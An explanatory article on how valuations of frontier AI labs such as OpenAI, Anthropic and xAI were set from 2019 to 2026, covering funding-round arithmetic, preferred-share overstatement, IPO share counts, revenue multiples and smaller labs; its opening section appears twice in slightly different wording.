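# Valuations of frontier AI labs, 2019 to 2026

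## How a valuation is set and what it measures

Frontier AI labs train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew by selling shares to private investors. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and is best known for ChatGPT. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021, and Elon Musk started xAI in 2023. Google and Meta build similar models, but their labs are part of much larger listed companies, so investors cannot buy shares in the labs alone.

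OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in March 2025 to $852 billion a year later, and Anthropic's from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, according to company announcements collected in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson 2026). When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, the press put its valuation at about $1.5 trillion.

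An AI lab's valuation is the price of all its equity, inferred from the sale of a small part of it. It is usually far larger than the amount of money raised. It also differs from the value of the lab's operations, because it includes the lab's cash and subtracts its debts.

### A priced funding round

In a typical private round, the company and its lead investors negotiate the pre-money valuation, which is the value of the company's equity just before the new money arrives. Dividing that value by the number of existing shares gives the price per share, and dividing the new money by that price gives the number of new shares. The post-money valuation is the price per share multiplied by the total number of shares, old and new, so it equals the pre-money valuation plus the new money.

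OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of investment on February 27 at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Amazon was to invest $50 billion, and SoftBank and Nvidia $30 billion each. More investors joined, and OpenAI (2026) closed the round on March 31 with $122 billion of committed capital. Adding that to the $730 billion gives the $852 billion valuation reported in headlines. If OpenAI had had 7.3 billion shares before the round (an invented number), the price would have been $100 per share. The investors would have received 1.22 billion new shares, making a total of 8.52 billion shares at $100 each.

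The post-money figure grows with the size of the round even when nobody changes their mind about the company. OpenAI's was $840 billion in February, and the further $12 billion came entirely from extra investors paying the same price. The buyers of about 14% of the company set the price for the other 86%, whose owners sold nothing. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of Amazon's money depended on a listing or a technical milestone, so the total counts promises as well as cash.

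### Why the newest shares are worth more than the rest

Private investors almost always buy preferred shares rather than common (ordinary) shares. Preferred shares usually give their holders the right to get their money back before common shareholders if the company is acquired or closes. In a good outcome, holders convert them into common shares and take their percentage like everyone else. Multiplying the price of a preferred share by the total number of shares treats every share as if it carried the same right.

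A hypothetical company has 90 million common shares. An investor buys 10 million new preferred shares at $10 each, for $100 million, which makes the post-money valuation $1 billion. A buyer will soon acquire the company for either $1.2 billion or $80 million, with equal odds. At $1.2 billion, the investor converts to common stock and receives a tenth, or $120 million. At $80 million, the investor has first claim on the proceeds and takes all of them. The average is $100 million, so $10 a share was a fair price for the preferred stock. The common holders get either $1.08 billion or nothing, an average of $540 million, or $6 a share. All the shares together are therefore worth $640 million, and the $1 billion valuation overstates that by 56%. A tenth of the company without first claim would have been worth $64 million, so the investor paid the other $36 million for that right.

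*Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) measured this effect in 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. On average, the reported valuation was 48% above the paper's estimate of fair value, and for 14 companies it was more than double. The accepted manuscript (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2019) estimated that common shares were overvalued by 56% and that 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

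Their method runs the usual calculation backwards. They took the rights of each share class from the companies' certificates of incorporation, which are legal filings, and wrote down what each class would receive at any sale or listing value. Then they solved for the company value at which the newest investors had paid a fair price:

I = E[e^(−rT) × f(X)]

Here I is the amount invested, T the time until the sale or listing, r the risk-free interest rate, X the company's value at that point, and f the contractual rule that turns X into a payout for the new investors. E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted for risk as in financial models. Once the company's value is known, every other class of share can be priced.

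The working paper Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) gives a simple example that helps in thinking about the labs. A company that earlier raised $50 million raises another $100 million on standard terms, at a post-money valuation of $1 billion. The paper estimates its fair value at $771 million, so the headline valuation is 30% too high. If the new investors have a right to twice their money back, the overstatement rises to 94%. If they instead invest $400 million, it falls to 14%, because less common stock ranks below a large investor's shares to protect them. The example assumes yearly volatility of 90%, which seems high for a very large company, but varying that between 50% and 130% only moves the overstatement between 26% and 31%.

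The payments company Square was a more extreme case. In October 2014 it sold shares at $15.46 each, which valued its 388 million shares at $6 billion. The buyers were guaranteed a 20% gain if Square went public. Gornall and Strebulaev used their model to estimate that the whole company was worth $2.2 billion. Square went public in November 2015 at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before the new money it raised.

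It is unclear how far this applies to the AI labs. For Anthropic, Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a data page from a marketplace in private shares, lists preferred shares with the simplest terms, under which holders get their money back once and no further share of the proceeds unless they convert. That suggests an overstatement closer to the simple case than to the 48% average. OpenAI is harder to judge. SoftBank disclosed that it was buying preferred shares, but Peterson points out that its announcement left out the rest of the capital structure. I would be surprised if the correction for either lab were zero or close to Square's.

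## How a valuation is set and what it measures

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three of them grew by selling shares to private investors: OpenAI, founded in 2015 and best known for ChatGPT; Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI researchers; and xAI, founded in 2023 by Elon Musk. Google and Meta build similar models, but their labs are part of much larger listed companies, so investors cannot buy shares in the labs alone.

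OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in March 2025 to $852 billion a year later, and Anthropic's rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, according to company announcements collected in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026). When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, the press put its valuation at about $1.5 trillion.

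A lab's valuation is the price of all its equity, inferred from the sale of a small part of it. The money raised is usually far smaller. The valuation also differs from the value of the lab's operations, because it includes the lab's cash and is reduced by its debts.

### A priced funding round

In a typical private funding round, the company and its lead investors negotiate the pre-money valuation, which is the value of the company's equity just before the new investment. Dividing this valuation by the number of existing shares gives the price per share, and dividing the new investment by that price gives the number of new shares. The post-money valuation is the price per share multiplied by the total number of shares after the round, so it equals the pre-money valuation plus the new investment.

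OpenAI's round of early 2026 shows the arithmetic. On February 27, OpenAI announced $110 billion of investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Amazon was to invest $50 billion, and SoftBank and Nvidia $30 billion each. More investors joined, and on March 31 OpenAI (2026) closed the round with $122 billion of committed capital. Adding that to $730 billion gives the $852 billion valuation reported in headlines. If OpenAI had had 7.3 billion shares before the round (a number invented for easy division), the price would have been $100 per share. The investors would have received 1.22 billion new shares, bringing the total to 8.52 billion shares, worth $852 billion at that price.

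The post-money figure therefore grows with the size of the round even when investors' view of the company's worth stays the same. OpenAI's figure was $840 billion in February, and the later $12 billion increase came entirely from additional investors paying the same price. The buyers of about 14% of the company set the price used to value the rest, whose owners sold nothing. The total also includes money not yet paid, since $35 billion of Amazon's investment depended on a listing or a technical milestone, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported.

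### Why the newest shares are worth more than the rest

Investors in a private funding round usually buy preferred shares rather than common shares. Preferred shares usually give them the right to get their money back before common shareholders are paid if the company is sold or closes. In a good outcome, they convert their preferred shares into common shares and take their percentage like other shareholders. Multiplying the price of a preferred share by the total number of shares treats every share as if it carried the same right.

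In an invented example, a company has 90 million common shares. An investor buys 10 million new preferred shares at $10 each, for $100 million, which makes the post-money valuation $1 billion. A buyer will soon acquire the company for either $1.2 billion or $80 million, with equal odds. At $1.2 billion, the investor converts to common stock and receives a tenth, or $120 million. At $80 million, the investor has first claim and takes all of it. The average is $100 million, so $10 a share was a fair price for the preferred stock. The common holders get $1.08 billion or nothing, an average of $540 million, or $6 a share. All the shares together are therefore worth $640 million, and the $1 billion valuation overstates that by 56%. A tenth of the company without the first claim would have been worth $64 million, so the investor paid the other $36 million for the right to be paid first.

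Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, measured this effect in 135 American unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Reported valuations averaged 48% above their estimates of fair value, and 14 were more than double the estimate. In the accepted manuscript, Gornall and Strebulaev (2019) estimated that common shares were overvalued by 56%, and 65 of the 135 companies had corrected valuations below $1 billion.

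They took the rights of each share class from the companies' certificates of incorporation, which are legal filings, and worked out what each class would receive at any sale or listing value. Then they solved for the company value at which the newest investors had paid a fair price:

I = E[e^(−rT) × f(X)]

Here I is the amount invested, T the time until the sale or listing, r the risk-free interest rate, X the value of the company at that time, and f the contractual rule that turns X into a payout for the new investors. E is the average over possible outcomes, with probabilities adjusted for risk. Once the company's current value is known, every other class of share can be priced.

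The working paper Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) includes a simple case that helps in thinking about the labs. A company that has previously raised $50 million raises $100 million on standard terms, at a post-money valuation of $1 billion. Its fair value in the model is $771 million, so the headline valuation is 30% too high. If the new investors have a right to twice their money back, the overstatement rises to 94%. If they invest $400 million instead of $100 million, it falls to 14%, because a company that has just taken in so much cash cannot be worth much less than its headline valuation. The model assumes a yearly volatility of 90%, which seems high for a very large company, but varying it from 50% to 130% keeps the overstatement in the first case between 26% and 31%.

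The payments company Square was a more extreme case. In October 2014 it sold shares at $15.46 each, which implied a valuation of $6 billion for all 388 million shares. The buyers were guaranteed a 20% gain if Square went public. Under Gornall and Strebulaev's model, the whole company was worth $2.2 billion. Square listed in November 2015 at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before counting the money raised in the listing.

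It is uncertain how far this applies to the AI labs. *Anthropic stock*, a data page from the private-share marketplace Forge, lists preferred shares whose holders can either take back the amount they invested or convert their shares, but not both. These simple terms suggest an overstatement closer to the simple case than to Square's. OpenAI is harder to judge. SoftBank disclosed that it was buying preferred shares, but Peterson points out that its announcement didn't cover the rest of OpenAI's capital structure.

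### Counting the shares

A stock market listing largely removes the problem of unequal shares, because preferred shares normally convert into common shares and all holders then own much the same kind. The valuation still depends on which shares are counted. The basic count includes only existing shares, while the fully diluted count adds stock options and restricted shares that staff have not yet received.

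Anthropic's IPO valuation differed by roughly $400 billion depending on whether it was based on outstanding or fully diluted shares. The company first marketed its shares at $70 to $78. At $78, Reuters calculated a valuation of $1.02 trillion from the outstanding shares, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). Dina's *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) gives about $1.4 trillion at the same price on a fully diluted basis. These totals imply about 13 billion outstanding shares and 18 billion fully diluted shares, which give valuations of about $1.09 trillion and $1.5 trillion at the final price of $83.

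| Count | Shares | At $78 | At $83 | $83 value against $965 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 13.1 billion | $1.02 trillion | $1.09 trillion | 12% higher |
| Fully diluted | 17.9 billion | $1.4 trillion | $1.49 trillion | 54% higher |

The lower row agrees with the *Financial Times*' figure of $1.49 trillion, which Dina (2026) repeats in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*. Both rows are slightly low because Anthropic sold 1.10 billion new shares, about 300 million more than the 801 million it first marketed (Anthropic, 2026). At $83 each, the extra shares add roughly $25 billion.

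Anthropic's value had risen since May by an eighth or by more than half, depending on which share count was used to calculate the $965 billion. Venture investors conventionally use the fully diluted count, which includes shares not yet issued, and Forge's data help check whether that was the case here. Dividing $965 billion by the May round's main price, $589.01 a share before a later split, gives 1.638 billion shares. The same calculation for the February round, at $380 billion and $259.14 a share, gives 1.466 billion, so the count grew by 172 million. Forge lists 264 million shares issued in the May round, 163 million of them at $20.93 or $50.48, presumably because investors were converting older notes at prices agreed long before. If the February count had covered only existing shares, it would have grown by at least 264 million, so it must already have included some shares that had not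 yet been issued.

The right figure to compare with $965 billion is therefore $1.49 trillion. A reader of the Reuters report could easily compare $1.02 trillion with $965 billion instead, which would be misleading. Part of the 54% increase is new money. Anthropic raised about $91.6 billion from the listing and $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies at the same price. Assuming the share counts in the filing included the shares about to be sold, as is normal, the old shareholders' part was worth about $1.4 trillion, about 45% more than in May.

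Even the fully diluted figure overstates a company's value, because it counts an employee's option as if it were a share. An option is worth less, since the employee must pay to turn it into a share. Gornall and Strebulaev object more strongly to counting options that a private company has set aside but not granted, since a company cannot make itself more valuable by authorising more options. In their simple case, excluding ungranted options equal to 5% of the shares cuts the overstatement from 30% to 23%.

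### Tender offers and OpenAI's recapitalization

A valuation can also be set without the company raising money. In a tender offer, a company lets staff and sometimes early investors sell existing shares to buyers it has approved, at one price and within a set period. The company receives nothing and the number of shares stays the same, so the pre-money and post-money valuations are equal. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of stock this way to buyers including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

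Only 1.3% of OpenAI changed hands in the tender. Unlike in an open market, the company decided who could sell, how much, and to whom. But buyers of staff shares generally don't get the protections of preferred stock, so in that respect a tender price reflects the value of an ordinary share better than the price of preferred stock does.

OpenAI soon used that $500 billion valuation to value the stakes in its restructured company. Since 2019, investors had owned claims on a subsidiary of OpenAI's nonprofit, and their profits were capped. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, whose ordinary stock has no profit cap. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%,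 which OpenAI valued at $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, valued at $135 billion. Staff and other investors held the remaining 47%, worth $235 billion at the same valuation.

Nobody paid the $130 billion or the $135 billion. Both figures come from applying the $500 billion price from the staff sale to the 26% and 27% stakes set in the recapitalization. The foundation gave up an open-ended claim on profits above the caps in return for its 26% stake, plus a warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. No market had ever priced the claim it gave up, so the $130 billion figure doesn't show whether the exchange was fair.

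The change also affects comparisons over time, because OpenAI valuations from before October 2025 are prices for capped claims and later ones are prices for uncapped stock. Some of the later increase may reflect better terms for investors, but the amount is unknown. A cap of 100 times the investment matters only to investors who expect to reach it. The value of the foundation's holding has since risen with each new valuation. In February 2026 OpenAI put it at over $180 billion, about a quarter of the $730 billion pre-money valuation.

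### Mergers under common control: xAI

xAI began with conventional rounds. It had raised about $135 million by December 2023, when it told regulators that it was seeking up to $1 billion. The prices that followed came partly from outside investors and partly from deals between companies that Musk controlled.

| Date | Event | Value put on xAI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Raises $6 billion | $24 billion post-money |
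| December 2024 | Raises $6 billion | About $50 billion, by press reports |
| March 2025 | Merges with X in exchange for shares | $80 billion |
| January 2026 | Raises $20 billion | About $230 billion, by press reports |
| February 2026 | SpaceX acquires it in exchange for shares | $250 billion |
| June 2026 | SpaceX lists on the stock market | None |

In March 2025 xAI acquired X, formerly Twitter. Musk said the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt). In February 2026 SpaceX acquired the combined firm in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Each xAI share was converted into 0.1433 SpaceX shares.

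When both sides of a merger pay in shares, the ratio between their valuations matters far more than the dollar figures. SpaceX was valued at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, which gave xAI's holders a fifth of the merged company. They would have received the same fifth at $100 billion and $25 billion. Because one person controlled both companies, there was also less of the hard bargaining that normally makes a merger price informative. Recent outside transactions provide some check on the ratio. xAI's January round had valued it at about $230 billion, and a sale of SpaceX shares in December 2025 had valued that company at $800 billion. Those prices would have given xAI's holders about 22%, so the actual split was close to them but slightly favoured SpaceX. The $1.25 trillion total was about a fifth higher than those outside prices supported.

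SpaceX listed in June 2026 at nearly $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times. The market has since priced the merged company every trading day, but a single share covers rockets, satellite internet, a social network and an AI lab. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) therefore calls Anthropic the first "pure-play" maker of frontier models to go public. Valuing xAI at a fifth of SpaceX's $1.75 trillion, or $350 billion, assumes that the AI and rocket businesses gained in the same proportion after February. That assumption can't be checked against a market price, because xAI's former shareholders now own SpaceX stock and there are no xAI shares left for the public to buy.

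## Valuations and revenue multiples, lab by lab

A revenue multiple is a lab's valuation divided by its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a year. In March 2026 OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month, a run rate of $24 billion. At a valuation of $852 billion, its multiple was 35.5.

The table below is in billions of dollars. Figures marked (p) come from press reports and the rest from the companies. Each multiple uses a run rate published close to the deal.

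| Date | Deal | Lead investors | Amount | Valuation | Run rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | | | |
| Jul 2019 | Investment | Microsoft | 1 | Undisclosed | – | – |
| 2021 | Tender offer | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 14 (p) | – | – |
| Jan 2023 | Investment | Microsoft | 10 (p) | 29 (p) | – | – |
| Feb 2024 | Tender offer | Thrive Capital (p) | Undisclosed | 80 (p) | 2 (p) | 40 |
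| Oct 2024 | Funding round | Thrive Capital | 6.6 | 157 | 3.6 (p) | 44 |
| Mar 2025 | Funding round | SoftBank | 40 | 300 | 4 | 75 |
| Oct 2025 | Tender offer | Thrive, SoftBank, MGX and others (p) | 6.6 (p) | 500 (p) | 12 | 42 |
| Mar 2026 | Funding round | SoftBank, a16z, D. E. Shaw Ventures, MGX, TPG, T. Rowe Price | 122 | 852 | 24 | 35.5 |
| Nov 2026 | Funding round, still open | UAE investors, Coatue (p) | 11 of up to 20 (p) | 1,250 (p) | 50 (p) | 25 |
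| **Anthropic** | | | | | | |
| May 2021 | Series A | Jaan Tallinn | 0.12 | Undisclosed | – | – |
| Apr 2022 | Series B | Sam Bankman-Fried | 0.58 | Undisclosed | – | – |
| May 2023 | Series C | Spark Capital | 0.45 | 4.1 (p) | – | – |
| Early 2024 | Series D | Menlo Ventures (p) | 0.75 (p) | 18.4 (p) | 0.1 (p) | About 180 |
| Mar 2025 | Series E | Lightspeed | 3.5 | 61.5 | 1 | 62 |
| Sep 2025 | Series F | ICONIQ | 13 | 183 | 5 | 37 |
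| Feb 2026 | Series G | GIC, Coatue | 30 | 380 | 14 | 27 |
| May 2026 | Series H | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | 65 | 965 | 47 | 20.5 |
| Nov 2026 | Stock market listing | Public investors | 81.3 (p) | 1,490 (p) | 68 (p) | 22 |

OpenAI's multiple of 75 for March 2025 is the least reliable in the table, because its revenue was growing so fast that using a figure from a few months later can more than halve the multiple. The 75 is based on revenue of $1 billion a quarter, or $4 billion a year, which OpenAI later reported for the end of 2024. By June 2025 it was reporting a run rate of $10 billion, which would lower the multiple to 30.

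The choice between current and expected revenue matters just as much. Fortune (2024) calculated that OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion was 13 times the $11.6 billion in revenue it expected the following year. The valuation was 44 times August's revenue of $300 million, annualized.

### Why Anthropic's multiple fell as its price rose

Between September 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose 5.3-fold while its revenue run rate rose 9.4-fold, from $5 billion to the $47 billion that Anthropic (2026) announced with the May round. Its revenue multiple therefore fell from 37 to 20.5. The September valuation was about four times the run rate Anthropic reached eight months later.

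Investors who pay a high multiple are mostly paying for growth that hasn't happened yet. As that growth arrives, the multiple can fall without investors becoming more pessimistic, although a fall can also mean that they expect slower growth from then on.

Anthropic's revenue multiple fell less steadily than the three funding rounds suggest. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in the company at a valuation that the press put at about $350 billion. The run rate was then around $7 billion, so the multiple was about 50. February's round included part of that money at a pre-money valuation of $350 billion, and by then the run rate had doubled. Much of the drop to 27 came from revenue growth in the three months after the price was agreed.

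Anthropic's multiple stopped falling at the listing, when the listing price put it at 22, slightly above May's. The prospectus gave third-quarter revenue only as a ratio, 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024. In *Anthropic, First Read*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated that this was about $16.9 billion, or $68 billion a year, and noted that revenue had grown by fewer dollars than in the previous quarter for the first time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also saw a slowdown in the third quarter but thought growth was probably picking up again in the fourth.

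### How far the revenue figures can be compared

Run rates are unaudited, and each company chooses when to publish them. *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that before its filing, Anthropic had published run rates but nothing else from its income statement, such as quarterly revenue, margins, or profit or loss.

The filing allows a partial check of the run rate Anthropic claimed in August 2025, which was more than $5 billion. Third-quarter revenue was up 1,127% on a year earlier, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Working back from $16.9 billion gives about $1.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025, or $5.5 billion a year, which fits Anthropic's claim well.

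Even an accurate run rate can make a fast-growing company look cheaper than its previous year's revenue does. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, as Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). February's $380 billion valuation was 27 times the run rate but 83 times 2025 revenue. The lower multiple is more useful only if sales continue at the latest month's level.

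The two labs also count some sales differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) attributes the difference to an accounting judgement about which company is the principal in a sale, meaning the one that controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

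Gross counting makes Anthropic's revenue look bigger and its multiple smaller. In September, a source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would reduce its revenue by about 6% to 10%. If that estimate also held in February 2026, Anthropic's multiple that month would rise from 27 to about 29 or 30, against OpenAI's 35.5 a month later. The accounting difference would then explain a quarter to a third of the gap. The rest is harder to explain by growth, since Anthropic was growing much faster, which would normally give it the higher multiple.

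### OpenAI's autumn round

In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It had told investors in August to expect annualized revenue of nearly $70 billion. In September it told them to expect $50 billion, according to *Financial Times* reporting summarised in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). Axios reported that OpenAI said publicly at the start of September that it was on track to exceed $40 billion. Deutscher describes the $50 billion as net revenue, so some of the difference may come from what OpenAI was counting.

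Some investors objected to the price, and in late October OpenAI lowered it by 11%, to $1.25 trillion. The revenue figure had dropped by almost 30%, so investors who had held out for a discount were being asked to pay a higher multiple. The original price was about 20 times revenue of nearly $70 billion, close to Anthropic's multiple in May, while the reduced price was 25 times the lower revenue figure.

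OpenAI also cut the round's target size to about $20 billion at the end of October, after some investors reduced their commitments during a fall in AI stocks (Dina, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, 2026). On November 6 investors wired $11 billion in a first close, when the first group of buyers completes its purchase.

Reports disagree about how much OpenAI then raised. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) repeated a CNBC report that the total had reached $15 billion by November 12. Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026) cited a December 1 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had secured only about $11 billion and had given investors more time. The newspaper may have been counting only the first close. One financial adviser told the newspaper that none of their wealthy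 clients had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. Two weeks before the *Financial Times* report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that demand for AI shares far outstripped supply.

It is also unclear whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, follows CNBC in saying it doesn't, which would make it a pre-money valuation. Deutscher writes that the deal is expected to value the company at that figure, which suggests a post-money valuation. The difference is less than 2% in a $20 billion round, so the multiple is about 25 either way.

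In early December the round was still open, and OpenAI planned to list in the first half of 2027. Its valuation had risen 47% since March while its reported run rate had roughly doubled, so its multiple was now falling for the same reason Anthropic's had.

### Anthropic on the stock market

Investors first expected Anthropic to list at about $2 trillion, while one shareholder reportedly suggested aiming closer to $1 trillion. The company sold its shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion fully diluted. Stan counts about 980 million shares sold, for roughly $81 billion, whereas Anthropic's figure of 1.10 billion shares gives about $91.6 billion. Trading began on November 19 at $111.50, 34% above the sale price, and the shares closed just above $97. Major US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day on worries about AI.

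Reported valuations for that day differed widely. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) put the company briefly above $2 trillion, which fits the opening price and the fully diluted share count. *Anthropic's $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* (Cirrone and Chu, 2026) evidently used the closing price and only the outstanding shares.

The shares then fell below the listing price, touching $73.85 in the last week of November. On November 30 they rose 15.9% to $106.45, their first close above $100, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On December 3 they closed at $121.04 after six days of gains. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) gives a market value of $1.58 trillion at that price, counting only outstanding shares, just short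 of Meta's $1.63 trillion. Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion on the fully diluted share count used for the $1.5 trillion listing figure.

On that count, and with third-quarter revenue throughout, Anthropic's multiple rose from about 20 at the November low to about 32 on December 3. Company news may have changed expectations, but a swing that large in under two weeks makes it hard to treat any single day's price as a settled judgement. Private rounds hide such swings because months pass between prices. If Anthropic had raised money privately in late November, its official valuation might have stayed near the low until the next round.

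Anthropic will join the Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, on December 21. Funds that track the index will then have to buy its shares regardless of price. This doesn't guarantee that the shares will rise. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined in July, according to The Queenslander's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026).

OpenAI had the higher revenue multiple in the spring, but by early December Anthropic was trading at about 32 times revenue and OpenAI was trying to sell shares at 25 times.

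### The smaller labs

| Lab | Deals | Valuation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Four rounds, June 2023 to September 2025 | €0.24bn, €2bn, €5.8bn (p), then €11.7bn | Still independent after the last of these |
| Safe Superintelligence | September 2024 and April 2025 | $5bn, then $32bn (p) | A co-founder left for Meta in 2025 |
| Thinking Machines | $2bn first round, July 2025 | $12bn (p) | First product in October 2025 |
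| Zhipu | Hong Kong listing, January 2026 | $6.6bn | Above $38bn by late February (p) |
| MiniMax | Hong Kong listing, January 2026 | $6.5bn | Above $38bn by late February (p) |
| Moonshot | $500m round, December 2025 | $4.3bn (p) | Reported talks at $10bn or more in early 2026 |
| Inflection | $1.3bn round, June 2023 | $4bn (p) | Microsoft deal, March 2024: $650m (p) |
| Adept | $350m round, March 2023 | $1bn (p) | Amazon deal, June 2024: $330m (p) |
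| Character.AI | $150m round, March 2023 | $1bn | Google deal, August 2024: $2.7bn (p) |

Mistral, a French lab founded in 2023, raised money at a higher price in each round. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make advanced chips, was the largest investor in Mistral's September 2025 round, putting in €1.3 billion for about 11% of the lab.

Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines had no revenue when investors first valued them, so they had no revenue multiple. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with the stated plan of selling nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines in 2025. Investors were paying for a small group of researchers and a probably slim chance that the group would build the next leading lab. Ignoring later dilution and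 the years of waiting, investors at a $32 billion valuation break even on average if the company has a 1-in-30 chance of reaching Anthropic's May 2026 valuation and is otherwise worthless. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely. The researchers are also free to leave, and two of Thinking Machines' co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

The Chinese listings gave much smaller businesses a public valuation. MiniMax, which makes chatbots and video generators, had revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, or about $71 million a year. Its listing price valued it at roughly 90 times that annual figure, and the shares doubled on the first day. Zhipu, which sells models mainly to Chinese companies and public bodies, listed at more than 120 times its annualized revenue for the first half of 2025. By late February the market valued each company at more than 500 times the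 annualized revenue in its prospectus. Those multiples overstate the ratio to February revenue, because both companies' sales were growing quickly. Each company had also sold only about a tenth of its shares or less, so buyers were competing for a small supply. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, developed inside the hedge fund High-Flyer and had no outside shareholders in its first years, so no investment had set a price for it.

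### Licensing and hiring deals

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all stopped trying to compete at the frontier in 2024, through similar deals. In each case, a large technology company paid to license the lab's technology and hired its founders and many of its researchers. The lab survived, but without most of the people investors had backed. Such deals are quicker than acquisitions and draw less scrutiny from competition authorities, although regulators in the United States and Britain looked into some of them.

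Shareholders fared very differently. Microsoft paid about a sixth of Inflection's last valuation, and Amazon paid about a third of Adept's. Character.AI's investors, however, were bought out with Google's money at a reported valuation of $2.5 billion, two and a half times the company's valuation a year earlier.

In early 2024, Anthropic's revenue run rate was only about $100 million, so revenue barely set it apart from Inflection, Character.AI and Adept. But it had up to $6 billion promised by Amazon and Google, far more than Inflection had raised, and a product that businesses paid for each time they used it. Each better model could therefore bring in more revenue, and that revenue helped to justify the next funding round. Inflection and Character.AI ran chatbots that most people used for free, and Adept was still trying to get its software agents to work reliably. All three faced steeply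 rising training costs with little income to show new investors.

Whether a lab stayed independent depended on more than how much money it had raised. Mistral had raised less than Inflection by early 2024, but it stayed independent, training smaller models and finding business customers in Europe. The founders' wishes also mattered, since none of these deals could have worked if the founders had refused to move. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines raised more than any of the three labs that gave up their independence, but they depend at least as heavily on a few people whom larger rivals would like to hire.

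## Losses, round sizes and the investors who pay

Labs that stayed at the frontier, like those that left it, must pay for computing before they know what it will earn. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of more than $8 billion, which means it spent more than $2.70 for every dollar of revenue.

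That gap almost closed in 2026. The second- and third-quarter figures below come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
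| Third | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on two costs. It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones, and it booked a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

### Why the net loss was so much larger

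Anthropic's operating losses for the first nine months of 2026 were about $1.3 billion, but its net loss was $104 billion. An accounting charge on its financing agreements made up $94 billion of that, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

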